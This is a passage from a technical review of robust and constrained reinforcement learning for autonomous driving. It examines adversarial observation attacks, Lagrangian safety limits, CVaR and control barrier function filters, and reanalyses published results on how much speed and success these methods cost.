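An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that a state-adversarial one may have no such policy among those that react only to the current observation. In their three-state example, the best ordinary policy gets no reward under attack, because the adversary can always show it a state that makes it choose the wrong action. A policy that acts at random still gets some reward, because it behaves the same whatever it observes. This kind of robustness conflicts with nominal performance, since a car that ignores its sensors can't drive.

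A less drastic remedy is to limit how much the policy's actions change when its observations change slightly. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss from an attack is at most

$$\alpha \, \max_{s} \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |r|$$

where $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the two sets of action probabilities. The bound is very loose. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, although no policy can earn more than 100 in total. It guarantees nothing until the distance falls below about 0.005. Its practical value is that it tells designers what to penalise in training.

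Zhang and colleagues tested this penalty on simulated robots and compared it with naive adversarial training, which attacks the policy's observations as it learns. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, ordinary training with PPO reached an average reward of 3,168 without attacks. Naive training reached 174 if it had attacked half the steps during learning and 6 if it had attacked all of them. The naively trained policies were also less robust, scoring 42 and 4 under the strongest attack, compared with 733 for the ordinary policy. The two versions with the penalty scored 3,523 and 3,704 without attacks and more than 1,200 under the strongest one. On Humanoid, a robot that is hard to train, the penalty raised the reward without attacks from 5,271 to more than 6,400. As in Derman and colleagues' pole-balancing test, the ordinary learner must have fallen short of the best nominal policy.

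Fan and colleagues apply a similar idea to the left turn, with two constraints:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{adv}}(o, a)\right] \le 0.01 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \pi(o) - \pi(o') \rVert^2\right] \le 0.01$$

Here o is the true observation and o′ the distorted one. $Q_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's estimate of its future reward. Since the adversary receives a reward of 1 for a collision, this is roughly the chance that the car's action leads to a crash. The first constraint keeps that chance low when the observations are accurate. Without it, the car may respond to a correct reading as if it were distorted and accelerate towards an oncoming vehicle. The second constraint keeps the car's action similar under true and distorted observations. An attack might change braking from 5 to 6 metres per second squared, but it should not turn braking into acceleration. Training enforces both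 constraints with the Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty on a constraint for as long as the policy violates it.

With clean observations, the robust policy completed every turn at an average of 12.57 metres per second, about 4% slower than SAC_Lag, the fastest policy in the comparison. Under the weakest attack, of size 0.01, it succeeded in 96% of episodes. Plain SAC, which is SAC_Lag without the safety constraint, succeeded in 99.2%, though the robust policy's results varied between training runs by more than that difference. The robust policy outperformed plain SAC only under stronger attacks. At size 0.03, it succeeded in 74.5% of episodes, compared with 35.4% for plain SAC.

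At a distortion limit of 0.05, however, the robust policy succeeded in 87.2% of episodes, more than at 0.03. Success against the worst possible attack can't rise with the limit, because every distortion allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05. The attacker must therefore have missed the most harmful distortions at 0.05. Results against a learned adversary are only upper bounds on worst-case performance, and a stronger attacker might lower them.

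### Disturbances that build up

Real disturbances often persist. Glare from a low sun, for example, can grow gradually and distort many observations in the same direction. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) study such disturbances in *TCRL*, limiting how far each one may differ from the one before.

Xu and colleagues' method works out which actions the policy might take under any distortion within the limit, without training an adversary. It trains a network to estimate the highest future safety cost those actions could cause, and the policy must keep this estimate below a threshold. Over a span of time, the policy's rewards must also not be strongly correlated from step to step, and their spread must not change abruptly. Xu and colleagues intend these two constraints to make the rewards harder for an attacker to predict and exploit.

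In the four test tasks, a simulated ball or car-like robot either circles an area or runs between safety boundaries. Without attacks, the robustly trained learner earned between 7% and 17% less reward than the same learner without robust training. Part of that loss reflects better compliance with the safety limit. In three of the tasks, the unprotected learner had some safety cost even without attacks, and the robust one had none. In the fourth, Car-Run, neither learner had any safety cost without attacks, so the robust learner's 6.6% lower reward is a cleaner measure of what robust training sacrifices. Under the linked attack, the unprotected learner's safety cost rose to 30.78 and the robust learner's to 0.18.

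The attack on Car-Run also raised the robust learner's reward, from 760 to 900. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the learner's defensive strategy. But the attacker was supposed to lower the reward, and leaving the observations unchanged would have kept it at 760, so the attack was evidently some way short of the worst case here too. These tasks contain no traffic, so they can't be used to estimate how much performance a car among other drivers would lose from adversarial training.

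### Attacks limited to critical moments

A car under constant attack in training has little chance to learn normal driving. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, argue that constant attacks are also unrealistic, because most of the danger in driving comes in a few moments. Their method, CARRL, lets the adversary disturb the observations in at most five of an episode's 30 steps. The adversary earns reward only for causing failures such as collisions, and it has to learn when to attack as well as what to distort.

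Because these attacks are rare, the policy has few examples of them to learn from. CARRL therefore stores normal and disturbed experience separately and draws half of each training batch from each store. It applies a consistency constraint, similar to the one Fan and colleagues use, only to the disturbed half.

Wei and colleagues tested CARRL on almost the same left turn that Fan and colleagues used, and each training run had 500 episodes. DARRL, an earlier robust method, trains with disturbances throughout the episode.

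| Training method | Success without attacks | Average speed without attacks (m/s) | Success at attack size 0.03 | Success at attack size 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 12.97 | 17.83% | 10.00% |
| SAC | 89.17% | 12.81 | 43.00% | 9.17% |
| SAC_Lag | 96.33% | 12.68 | 68.00% | 38.67% |
| DARRL | 81.67% | 12.73 | 48.17% | 34.83% |
| CARRL | 100% | 10.98 | 96.33% | 61.33% |

Without attacks, DARRL completed fewer turns, while CARRL matched PPO's perfect success rate but drove 15% slower. Wei and colleagues describe CARRL's slower driving as a trade-off towards more caution and stability. At an attack size of 0.03, CARRL's collision rate was 3.67%, compared with 82.17% for PPO. FNI, a safe-learning method without adversarial training, also completed every turn without attacks, but completed only 43.67% at the same attack size. CARRL kept its lead in lighter and denser traffic, but at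 an attack size of 0.07 it crashed in nearly four out of ten episodes.

To test the effect of constant attacks, Wei and colleagues also trained a version of CARRL whose adversary could attack at every step. In tests without attacks, both this version and DARRL had fewer successes and more collisions than the original CARRL. Wei and colleagues attribute the constant-attack version's results to the shortage of normal driving in its training. When they tested both versions of CARRL under constant attack, the original had a collision rate 26.83% lower, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower. More of its episodes must therefore have ended with neither a crash nor a completed turn, which evidently accounts for some of the difference in collision rate.

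It's unclear whether the 15% loss of speed is necessary. Fan and colleagues' policy was only about 4% slower than the fastest policy in its own tests, but it faced a different attacker. Wei and colleagues did not include that policy in their comparison, although several of the same researchers worked on both studies.

### How common would attacks have to be?

As in the invented left turn, the cautious choice is better on average only if bad conditions are common enough. Suppose a share p of episodes comes under attack. A policy's overall success rate is then

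$$(1 - p) \times \text{success without attacks} + p \times \text{success under attack}$$

If attackers target a share p of episodes, with an attack size of 0.03, PPO is expected to complete 100 − 82.17p percent of turns and DARRL 81.67 − 33.50p percent. DARRL therefore completes more turns than PPO only if attackers target more than about 38% of episodes. The same calculation for SAC_Lag gives about 7%. At an attack size of 0.07, these break-even shares rise to about 42% and 11%. CARRL has no break-even share on success because it completes as many turns as PPO without attacks and more with them.

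These break-even shares apply to deliberate attacks by a learned adversary that times its attacks, not to ordinary sensor noise, which has milder effects. Fan and colleagues tested random noise of size 0.05, but they measured how much it changed the car's acceleration, not how often the car crashed, so their results give no break-even share for noise. Deliberate attacks on 38% of left turns would be extraordinary, and even 7% seems far too high for normal traffic.

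Whether CARRL's protection justifies its slower driving depends on how often attacks happen. If the turn is 50 metres long, a length chosen for illustration, CARRL takes about 0.7 seconds longer than PPO on every turn at the average speeds in the table. It avoids 78.5 collisions per 100 attacked turns. If attackers targeted one turn in 10,000, CARRL would prevent one collision in about 12,700 turns and add roughly two and a half hours of total delay over those turns. Most people would accept that. If attackers targeted only one turn in a million, the delay per avoided collision would be about 250 hours, and protecting the sensors might be a better use of money.

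### The choice of baseline

The break-even shares also depend on which policy represents ordinary training. PPO was the strongest choice in Wei and colleagues' tests and had a perfect record when there were no attacks. But SAC_Lag is built on SAC, which completed only 89.17% of turns without attacks. SAC_Lag completed more turns than SAC both with and without attacks, so it has no loss in success to recover when SAC is the baseline. CARRL's driving policy also uses SAC. Its success rate without attacks was almost 11 percentage points higher than plain SAC's, and its speed was 14% lower.

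These gains may not be reliable either. In Fan and colleagues' tests, plain SAC completed every turn without attacks, so a constrained version could not do better. DARRL's result without attacks differed even more between the two papers, at 98.5% in Fan and colleagues' tests and 81.67% in Wei and colleagues'. With Fan and colleagues' figures, DARRL's break-even share against PPO at an attack size of 0.03 falls from 38% to about 3%. The two papers use slightly different traffic models, training settings and attackers, and DARRL's results vary widely between training runs, so a single comparison on one junction is weak evidence of how much performance a robust method loses when there are no attacks.

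### Adversaries in the surrounding traffic

The adversary can also control another road user, which might cut in front of the car or brake suddenly. These manoeuvres are closer to everyday danger than a distorted sensor reading. But if the other vehicle swerves into the car's path too late for any response, the policy learns little from the crash except perhaps to stay away from traffic.

*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) generates dangerous situations only if the car can still resolve them, and matches them to the car's current ability. Compared with a standard adversarial method, this approach cut the crash rate by 26% in relative terms, improved route completion, and needed only 59% of the training steps to reach the same performance.

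In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) train a driving policy against another vehicle that behaves realistically at first, then gradually attacks more aggressively and more often. Their simulations use traffic recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. In tests with aggressive traffic, a policy trained without an adversary crashed in 44% of episodes, completed 62% of its route on average and drove at 8.77 metres per second. Training against an adversary with fixed rules reduced crashes to 33%, but completion fell to 50% and speed to 5.99. The gradual method reduced crashes to 31% and raised completion to 69% and speed to 8.98. Nie and colleagues report that it also had the best overall results when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

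Those replayed recordings are the nearest thing in these experiments to ordinary traffic. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* gives detailed results for them, averaged over six learning algorithms with five training runs each. Policies that trained only on the recordings crashed in 20.9% of test episodes and completed 69.2% of the route. Policies that also trained against the paper's adversary, ADV-0, crashed in 15.9% and completed 74.2%. ADV-0 has a zero-sum reward, which Fan and colleagues and Ma and colleagues found unsuitable, but its design keeps its behaviour close to natural traffic. It also selects attacks at random, favouring the harmful ones:

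$$\text{probability of an attack} \propto e^{-J/\tau}$$

Here J is the return the car would earn under that attack. When τ is close to zero, the adversary always picks the worst attack, and the trained policy does less well, probably because the adversary overwhelms it early in training. When τ is large, the choice is nearly random and rarely exposes a weakness. A moderate value of 0.1 worked best. The more successful adversaries here are all restrained in some way. Ma and colleagues gave theirs a bonus reward for weaker disturbances, and Wei and colleagues limited theirs to five steps. Restraining the adversary may matter more than whether the game is zero-sum.

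Although training against the adversary improved results in replayed traffic, it can still reduce average performance. A policy that crashes in a fifth of ordinary episodes has a lot of room to improve, and the adversary gives it more varied practice than a limited set of recordings can. A stronger baseline would have less to gain. In the same paper, two existing motion planners became safer but less efficient after being retrained with ADV-0.

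## What do safety limits imposed during training cost?

Adversarial training changes the conditions a policy learns in, but the reward still sets the trade-off between speed and crashes. In constrained reinforcement learning, the limit d on expected safety cost sets this trade-off instead, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty for crashes to keep the policy within the limit. A limit that rules out the fastest policies lowers the highest reward a policy can earn. In experiments, though, larger losses of reward often come from how an algorithm approaches the limit.

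### How the penalty weight adjusts

The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one with an adjustable penalty:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) - \lambda \left( J_c(\pi) - d \right)$$

The weight λ is the number of reward points the algorithm deducts for each unit of expected cost. Training repeats a short cycle. The policy drives for a while, and the algorithm estimates its return and its safety cost. It then changes the policy slightly to raise the return minus λ times the cost. Finally it updates the weight, with a step size η:

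$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0, \; \lambda + \eta \, (J_c - d)\}$$

The weight rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. *SGPC* (2026) describes the usual version for neural networks, in which one network estimates future reward and another estimates future cost. Adding this method to the standard algorithms SAC and PPO gives SAC_Lag and PPO-Lagrangian.

In the invented left-turn example, suppose crashes now count only towards the safety cost, so turning early earns 8 points and holding back earns 4. An early turn crashes with probability 0.004, and the limit is 0.001 crashes per turn, so the car may turn early only a quarter of the time. It then earns 5 points on average. Without the limit, it would always turn early and earn 8, so the limit lowers its average by 3 points.

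The two options tie when 8 − 0.004λ = 4, at a weight of λ = 1,000. Below that weight, the best policy always turns early and exceeds the limit by 0.003, so the weight rises. Above it, the best policy always holds back and stays 0.001 under the limit, so the weight falls a third as fast. The policy therefore turns early for about a quarter of the training time and holds back for the rest. Its average cost over training equals the limit, but a designer who stops training at an arbitrary point gets a policy that either has four times the allowed cost or is needlessly cautious.

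Real policies change gradually, which makes these swings larger. The weight keeps rising until the cost has dropped below the limit, and by then it is too high. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compare the weight to what engineers call an integral controller, which responds only to the sum of past errors. Cost and weight then oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart. Their remedy adds two terms, shown here in simplified form:

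$$\lambda_k = K_I \sum_{i \le k} (J_{c,i} - d) + K_P \, (J_{c,k} - d) + K_D \, (J_{c,k} - J_{c,k-1})$$

The second term responds to the current violation and the third to how fast the cost is changing, so the penalty rises and falls sooner. On a simulated robot task where the ordinary method oscillated throughout training, this controller reduced the oscillation and greatly reduced violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates and offsets disturbances, and reports less oscillation in simulation.

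Constrained methods also often fail to eliminate violations, because the cost signal becomes sparse as violations become rarer, according to *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Suppose the limit is a crash in 0.5% of episodes and the policy crashes in 1%. A batch of 100 episodes still has a 37% chance of containing no crash, and after such a batch the algorithm lowers the penalty even though the policy crashes at twice the permitted rate.

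### Smaller steps and smoother penalties

Trust-region methods avoid the slowly adjusted weight. The best known, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), keeps each new policy π close to the current one, $\pi_k$, and requires its estimated cost to meet the limit:

$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \, \mathbb{E}\left[A_c(s,a)\right] \le d$$

Here $A_c$ is the extra future cost of an action compared with the current policy's usual behavior. At γ = 0.99 the fraction equals 100, so an error of 0.0001 in the average of $A_c$ shifts the estimated cost by 0.01. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey attribute CPO's weaker results to such approximation errors and also note its heavy computation (*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

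Other methods add a fixed penalty once the policy exceeds the limit. Hazra and colleagues argue that this makes learning unstable near the limit because the penalty starts abruptly. Their method gives a small bonus for staying within the limit, which changes smoothly into a penalty beyond it. The bonus levels off so that it doesn't outweigh the reward. On simulated running robots, a bonus setting of 0.1 brought higher rewards but frequent violations, while 0.5 kept the cost within the limit at a reasonable reward. The limit d was the same in both cases, so it does not by itself determine how cautious the trained policy is.

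### Why early crashes have lasting effects

*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) partly attributes the caution of constrained driving policies to primacy bias, the lasting influence of a learner's earliest experiences. An untrained policy drives badly and often violates the safety limits. These early violations can discourage exploration long after the policy can drive safely.

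In the left-turn example, suppose an untrained car crashes on half of its early turns. Its cost exceeds the limit by 0.499, so a single update raises λ as much as 499 crash-free updates lower it. The algorithm also estimates the crash probability of an early turn at 0.5, although a skilled policy would achieve 0.004. Given that estimate, the algorithm favors turning early only if λ falls below 8. Until then, the car does not turn early, so it gathers no experience that could correct the estimate.

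### Limits on the worst trips

A policy that meets its limit exactly may still have very serious crashes. Suppose a scrape has a cost of 1 and a severe crash a cost of 100. One policy scrapes something on 10% of trips, and another has a severe crash on 0.1% of trips. Both have an expected cost of 0.1 per trip, so any limit on expected cost allows both or neither.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst share α of trips. For α = 1%, the first policy has a CVaR of 1, because all of its worst trips end in a scrape. For the second, a tenth of the worst trips cost 100 and the others nothing, so its CVaR is 10. A designer who limits CVaR to 2 accepts the first policy and rejects the second. An algorithm can compute CVaR without sorting the trips:

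$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \min_{z} \left\{ z + \frac{1}{\alpha} \, \mathbb{E}\left[\max(C - z, 0)\right] \right\}$$

The best z is the cost that separates the worst share of trips from the rest. This cost is 1 for the first policy and 0 for the second.

CVaR is also the highest expected cost an adversary could produce by making any kind of trip up to 1/α times as likely. With α = 1%, the adversary can raise the share of trips with severe crashes from 0.1% to 10%, which again gives an average cost of 10. A limit on CVaR is therefore a form of robustness, and lowering α adds caution just as widening an uncertainty set does. A lower α also requires more data, since the worst 1% of 1,000 trips is only ten trips.

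The gain from a tail limit depends on how the designer measures cost. If every crash has a cost of 1 and crashes happen on fewer than 1% of trips, CVaR at 1% is 100 times the crash probability. Limiting CVaR has the same effect as a stricter limit on the average in that case. To have a different effect, a tail limit needs a cost that rises with the severity of the crash.

### Five constrained algorithms in recorded traffic

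Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested constrained learning on recorded traffic scenes from two public driving datasets, Waymo's and nuPlan. For each dataset, they trained policies on 5,000 scenes and tested them on 1,000 others, using a simulator in which the surrounding vehicles react to the car. The reward increases with progress along the route and decreases with heading error and distance from the lane centre. A collision or leaving the road incurs a cost of 2, regardless of severity.

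They compared CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with three other algorithms. TRPO-PID sets its penalty weight with Stooke and colleagues' controller. P3O adds a penalty once the policy exceeds the limit. OnCRPO raises the reward while the policy is within the limit and lowers the cost when the policy exceeds it.

Each algorithm was also trained in a second version that receives a prediction of how many steps remain before a violation. To train the predictor, the program works backwards through past drives and labels every moment with the number of steps to the next violation, up to 60. A small network learns to predict the probability that the violation falls in each two-step interval, and the policy receives these 30 probabilities along with its usual observations. This should let the policy distinguish a dangerous situation from one that only resembles an earlier crash.

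In the table, the first number in each pair is for the plain algorithm and the second for the version with prediction.

| Algorithm | Waymo: cost | Waymo: success | nuPlan: cost | nuPlan: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
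| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

Success here means only that the car reached its destination. For plain CPO on Waymo scenes, the success rate and the share of scenes in which the car left the road add up to 104%, so some scenes counted as successes even though the car left the road.

Among the plain algorithms on Waymo scenes, TRPO-PID has both the lowest cost and the lowest success rate, but poor control probably explains its low success better than caution does. Its policy rarely collided but steered badly, leaving the road in 36% of scenes, more than any other. Each departure adds 2 to the cost, so departures account for at least 0.72 of its total of 1.15, and collisions for at most 0.43. The other four algorithms show no clear trade-off between safety and success, and on nuPlan plain OnCRPO has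 both the lowest cost and the highest success rate.

All these policies could have improved on both measures at once. When the simulator replayed the human drivers' recorded routes, the car reached every destination with a cost of 0.16 on Waymo scenes and 0.07 on nuPlan. Keswani and Bhattacharyya did not test an unconstrained policy, so their results do not show how much the limit itself reduces success.

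Prediction raised average success across the five algorithms from 81% to 88% on Waymo scenes and lowered average cost from 1.95 to 1.43. On nuPlan, average success stayed at 75% and average cost rose from 2.42 to 2.78. Only P3O improved on both measures in both datasets. CPO's success and cost both fell on both datasets, and Keswani and Bhattacharyya suspect that its small policy updates combine with the prediction to make it too conservative. TRPO-PID completed many more trips on nuPlan with prediction, but its cost doubled.

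Many of these differences are statistically significant, but the tests treat the 1,000 scenes as the sample. They give little evidence of whether retraining would produce the same result, and each algorithm was trained only four times.

### Sensor noise and a change of dataset

A policy that meets a safety limit with clean sensors may not meet it with noisy ones, as SAC_Lag's collapse under attack showed. Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random noise to the distance readings in 500 Waymo scenes. Plain CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 even at fairly low noise, while CPO with prediction stayed below 3 at every level tested. The version with prediction also changed its actions less between clean and noisy readings. Prediction kept costs lower for the other algorithms too, under low to moderate noise. In return for CPO's lower success in clean conditions, prediction therefore gives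 it some protection, at least against random errors.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya also tested each policy on the dataset it was not trained on. Averaged over all ten versions, the success rate on Waymo scenes was 85% for policies trained on Waymo and 72% for those trained on nuPlan. On nuPlan scenes, it was 75% for policies trained on nuPlan and 68% for those trained on Waymo. The gap was smaller on nuPlan scenes, which fits their explanation that varied training data helps, since the Waymo scenes contain more vehicles, longer routes and more intersections.

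Prediction had mixed effects when policies trained on one dataset were tested on the other. It cut PPO-Lagrangian's cost by more than 40% in both directions, but also lowered its success rate by about 15 percentage points each time. CPO with prediction did better. After training on Waymo scenes, it reached 83% success on nuPlan at a cost of 0.86, compared with 78% and 1.33 after training on nuPlan itself.

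### Separating the limit from the rest of the system

To find the cost of a limit, a study has to add the limit and change nothing else. Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, come close to this at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. They added two components to SAC, separately and together. One limits the predicted collision risk. The other is an attention network, which weighs the surrounding vehicles by their relevance and copes with changes in their number and order. A run counts as frozen if the car neither crashes nor arrives within 25 seconds. The results for left turns were:

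| Version | Collisions | Success | Frozen | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 20.4% | 79.2% | 0.4% | 12.28 |
| SAC with risk limit | 13.2% | 84.2% | 2.6% | 10.96 |
| SAC with attention | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0.0% | 8.63 |
| SAC with both | 2.8% | 95.8% | 1.4% | 8.51 |

The risk limit slowed plain SAC by 11% but the attention version by only 1%. In both cases it reduced collisions, raised the success rate and caused a few more cars to freeze. Much of the speed that plain SAC lost was excessive, since it had averaged 44 km/h and Leng and colleagues hold that cars should cross an intersection at no more than 30 or 40 km/h.

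The attention network reduced collisions more than the risk limit did, which suggests that many crashes came from misjudging the traffic rather than from accepting risk. This weakens Leng and colleagues' comparison with other constrained algorithms, which had no attention network. The risk limit also corrects actions while the car is driving, so these figures combine the effects of training with those of filtering actions on the road.

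SAC_Lag, which has no such correction, gives a better idea of the training limit's own effect. It crashed in 12.6% of runs across left turns, right turns and straight crossings, compared with 15.2% for SAC, and drove less than 1% slower. CPO, which is also constrained, crashed in 25.9%. A constrained algorithm can therefore be less safe than an unconstrained one if it learns the task less well.

### Fear as a safety cost

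Several recent methods aim to improve safety without giving up efficiency by predicting danger before a crash. One of them, fear-neuro-inspired reinforcement learning (FNI), draws on the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in defensive reactions. FNI learns a model of the traffic and uses it to predict a few steps ahead. It combines predicted harm and uncertainty into a "fear" signal that discourages risky actions during training. NTU (2024), the Singapore university where FNI's developers work, reports that FNI had fewer collisions and traffic violations than other driving programs, but gives no speeds.

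A later method in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) keeps average fear within a tolerable range and does not forbid every frightening action. It also makes the crash penalty large enough that any drive ending in a violation scores less than any safe one. Hu and colleagues use a similar rule, which they take from FNI and an earlier method. Without a term for the risk constraint, their penalty is

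$$c^* = \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}(1-\gamma)} - \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where H is the number of steps before the crash. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the penalty is about 10.6. The best possible drive that crashes after ten steps then scores no more than a parked car. But this compares a certain crash with a certain escape. A one-in-a-thousand risk of the same crash adds only about 0.01 points of expected penalty, so the policy may still accept it to save time.

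### Risk shaping

Hu and colleagues' own method, game-theoretic risk shaping, predicts how other drivers will respond to the car and to one another. Several networks make the prediction, and their disagreement indicates how uncertain it is. The method combines predicted cost ĉ and uncertainty σ̂ into a single risk, whose average must stay below a limit:

$$f = 0.9 \, \hat{c} + 0.1 \, \hat{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f] \le 0.5$$

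It looks fewer steps ahead when uncertainty is high and treats nearby vehicles as closer than they are. The table gives success rates late in training for a left turn, and test results for a long route with junctions, a roundabout and a highway. Hu and colleagues show average speeds only in charts for other tests, so the last column comes from their driving score, which is weighted 80% on success rate and 20% on speed relative to the maximum.

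| Method | Left turn, lighter traffic: success | Left turn, denser traffic: success | Long route: success | Long route: collisions | Long route: implied speed (share of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 99% | 92% | 72% | 24% | 62% |
| SAC_Lag | 99% | 95% | 81% | 17% | 56% |
| FNI | 96% | 96% | 88% | 12% | 53% |
| Risk shaping | 98% | 98% | 95% | 5% | 70% |

In lighter traffic, ordinary SAC did slightly better than FNI and risk shaping. The protected methods did better in denser traffic and on the long route, where SAC crashed often. On that route, FNI appears to be slower than SAC, and risk shaping appears to be both faster and safer than SAC. However, the speeds in the table are doubtful, because the same calculation gives SAC a speed of 124% of the maximum on a route with two traffic lights. Either the scores or the stated formula must be wrong.

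In further tests in the CARLA simulator, on a left turn with pedestrians crossing, risk shaping had the highest success rate, but ordinary reinforcement learning had the highest average speed and many more collisions. Hu and colleagues describe FNI as slower and more conservative both on this turn and in highway emergencies. Risk shaping may therefore reduce the trade-off between safety and speed compared with FNI, but it did not eliminate that trade-off on the left turn.

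Better prediction accounts for much of the gain. On the long route, removing both the reasoning about other drivers and the adjustable look-ahead raised the collision rate late in training from 6% to about 13.5%, close to FNI's 14%. Hu and colleagues say they tuned the competing methods carefully and trained them under identical settings, but list the chosen settings only for their own method. Risk shaping also changes actions during tests when it predicts high risk, which gives it an advantage over SAC and SAC_Lag that does not come from training.

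### A mixture of experts on the highway

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) report both safety and efficiency with a method that uses up to 11 small networks, called experts. The car can speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lane, and each expert chooses from a different subset of these actions. If the first expert's choice would break a safe-distance rule, an expert without that action chooses instead, and this repeats until a choice satisfies the rule. The rule requires a gap large enough for the car to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. The rule also applies during training. In the main tests, the method had no training collisions, so crashes could not discourage exploration.

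Yan and colleagues trained the system at one traffic density and tested it at six. They report that it was nearly collision-free at all six and kept a competitive speed. In ordinary two-lane traffic, two simpler methods that also check for safe distances had no collisions either, and their reward was about 2% lower. The experts made a larger difference when the car had to leave the highway, succeeding in 80.2% of attempts, compared with 50.2% and 42.3% for the simpler methods.

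On a highway with more than two lanes, the system averaged 7.34 metres per second (about 26 km/h) without a collision. When neighbouring vehicles sometimes forced their way into its lane, it averaged 6.69 metres per second (about 24 km/h) and crashed in 13.4% of runs. Speeds were well below normal for a highway, as the car's top speed was 36 km/h and the surrounding traffic started at about 20 km/h. The simulator also supplied exact positions for all vehicles, so these runs did not test the distance rule with inaccurate measurements.

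The weakest part of the comparison is its ordinary reinforcement learner, which crashed in every two-lane training episode and in 91.4% of the two-lane tests. Yan and colleagues do not describe tuning the competing methods, so these crashes may reflect poor settings as much as the lack of a safety rule. Their Lagrangian learner crashed in 3.1% of two-lane tests but in 60% of highway exits, where it never completed the task.

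## When do safety filters on the road make a car too cautious?

Unlike a limit on average cost, a safety filter can stop a particular dangerous action while the car is driving. But the car loses time whenever the filter changes an action that would have been harmless. The less precisely the filter distinguishes dangerous actions from harmless ones, the more often the car brakes unnecessarily.

### The smallest correction

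Many filters use a control barrier function h(x), which is zero or positive when the state x is safe and negative otherwise. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

$$\dot{h}(x, u) \ge -\alpha \, h(x)$$

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h under action u, and α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, so does the permitted rate of fall, which keeps h from becoming negative. When the policy proposes an action $u_{\text{RL}}$, the filter applies the closest action that meets the condition:

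$$\min_{u} \; \lVert u - u_{\text{RL}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha \, h(x), \quad u_{\min} \le u \le u_{\max}$$

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) solves a problem of this kind at each step, with a separate condition for each nearby vehicle and road edge.

Car following needs only one condition. Suppose a car drives at v = 15 m/s behind another that drives at 9 m/s, and both can brake at up to b = 6 m/s². A suitable h is the gap that would remain if both cars braked fully to a standstill. Their braking distances are 18.75 and 6.75 metres, so h is the current gap minus 12 metres. In the worst case, the leading car is already braking as hard as it can. Then h changes at a rate of −v(1 + a/b), where a is the following car's acceleration, and the barrier condition becomes

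$$a \le b \left( \frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1 \right)$$

Now suppose the sensor may misread the gap by up to ε = 5 metres. A robust control barrier function has to satisfy the condition for every gap that fits the reading. The shortest one is the most demanding, so the filter replaces h with h − ε. With α = 0.5 per second, the highest permitted accelerations are:

| Measured gap | h | Exact measurement | Error of up to 5 m |
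|---|---|---|---|
| 47 m | 35 m | +1 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 42 m | 30 m | 0 m/s² | −1 m/s² |
| 32 m | 20 m | −2 m/s² | −3 m/s² |
| 12 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² | −7 m/s² (impossible) |

At a measured gap of 32 metres, if the policy proposes to hold its speed, the filter brakes at 2 m/s² instead. If the policy proposes to brake at 4 m/s², the filter leaves the action unchanged in both versions.

### Margins sized for the largest error

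A fixed margin for measurement error reduces speed by the largest share in dense traffic, where gaps are short. When both cars drive equally fast, h equals the gap, and the following car may drive at up to α times the gap. At a measured gap of 30 metres, it may drive at 15 m/s if the measurement is exact and at 12.5 m/s if it could be off by 5 metres. At 10 metres, the margin lowers the limit from 5 m/s to 2.5 m/s, and at 5 metres the robust filter stops the car. The filter also subtracts the full 5 metres at all times, even if the typical error is only 1 metre.

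The constant α also adds caution. A value of 0.5 amounts to a following distance of two seconds, and a smaller value makes the car brake earlier. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) tested four values of a similar setting in simulated traffic. None led to a collision, so the strictest value had no measurable safety benefit, but it reduced the number of vehicles reaching their destinations by 15% compared with the best setting.

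### When no action is permitted

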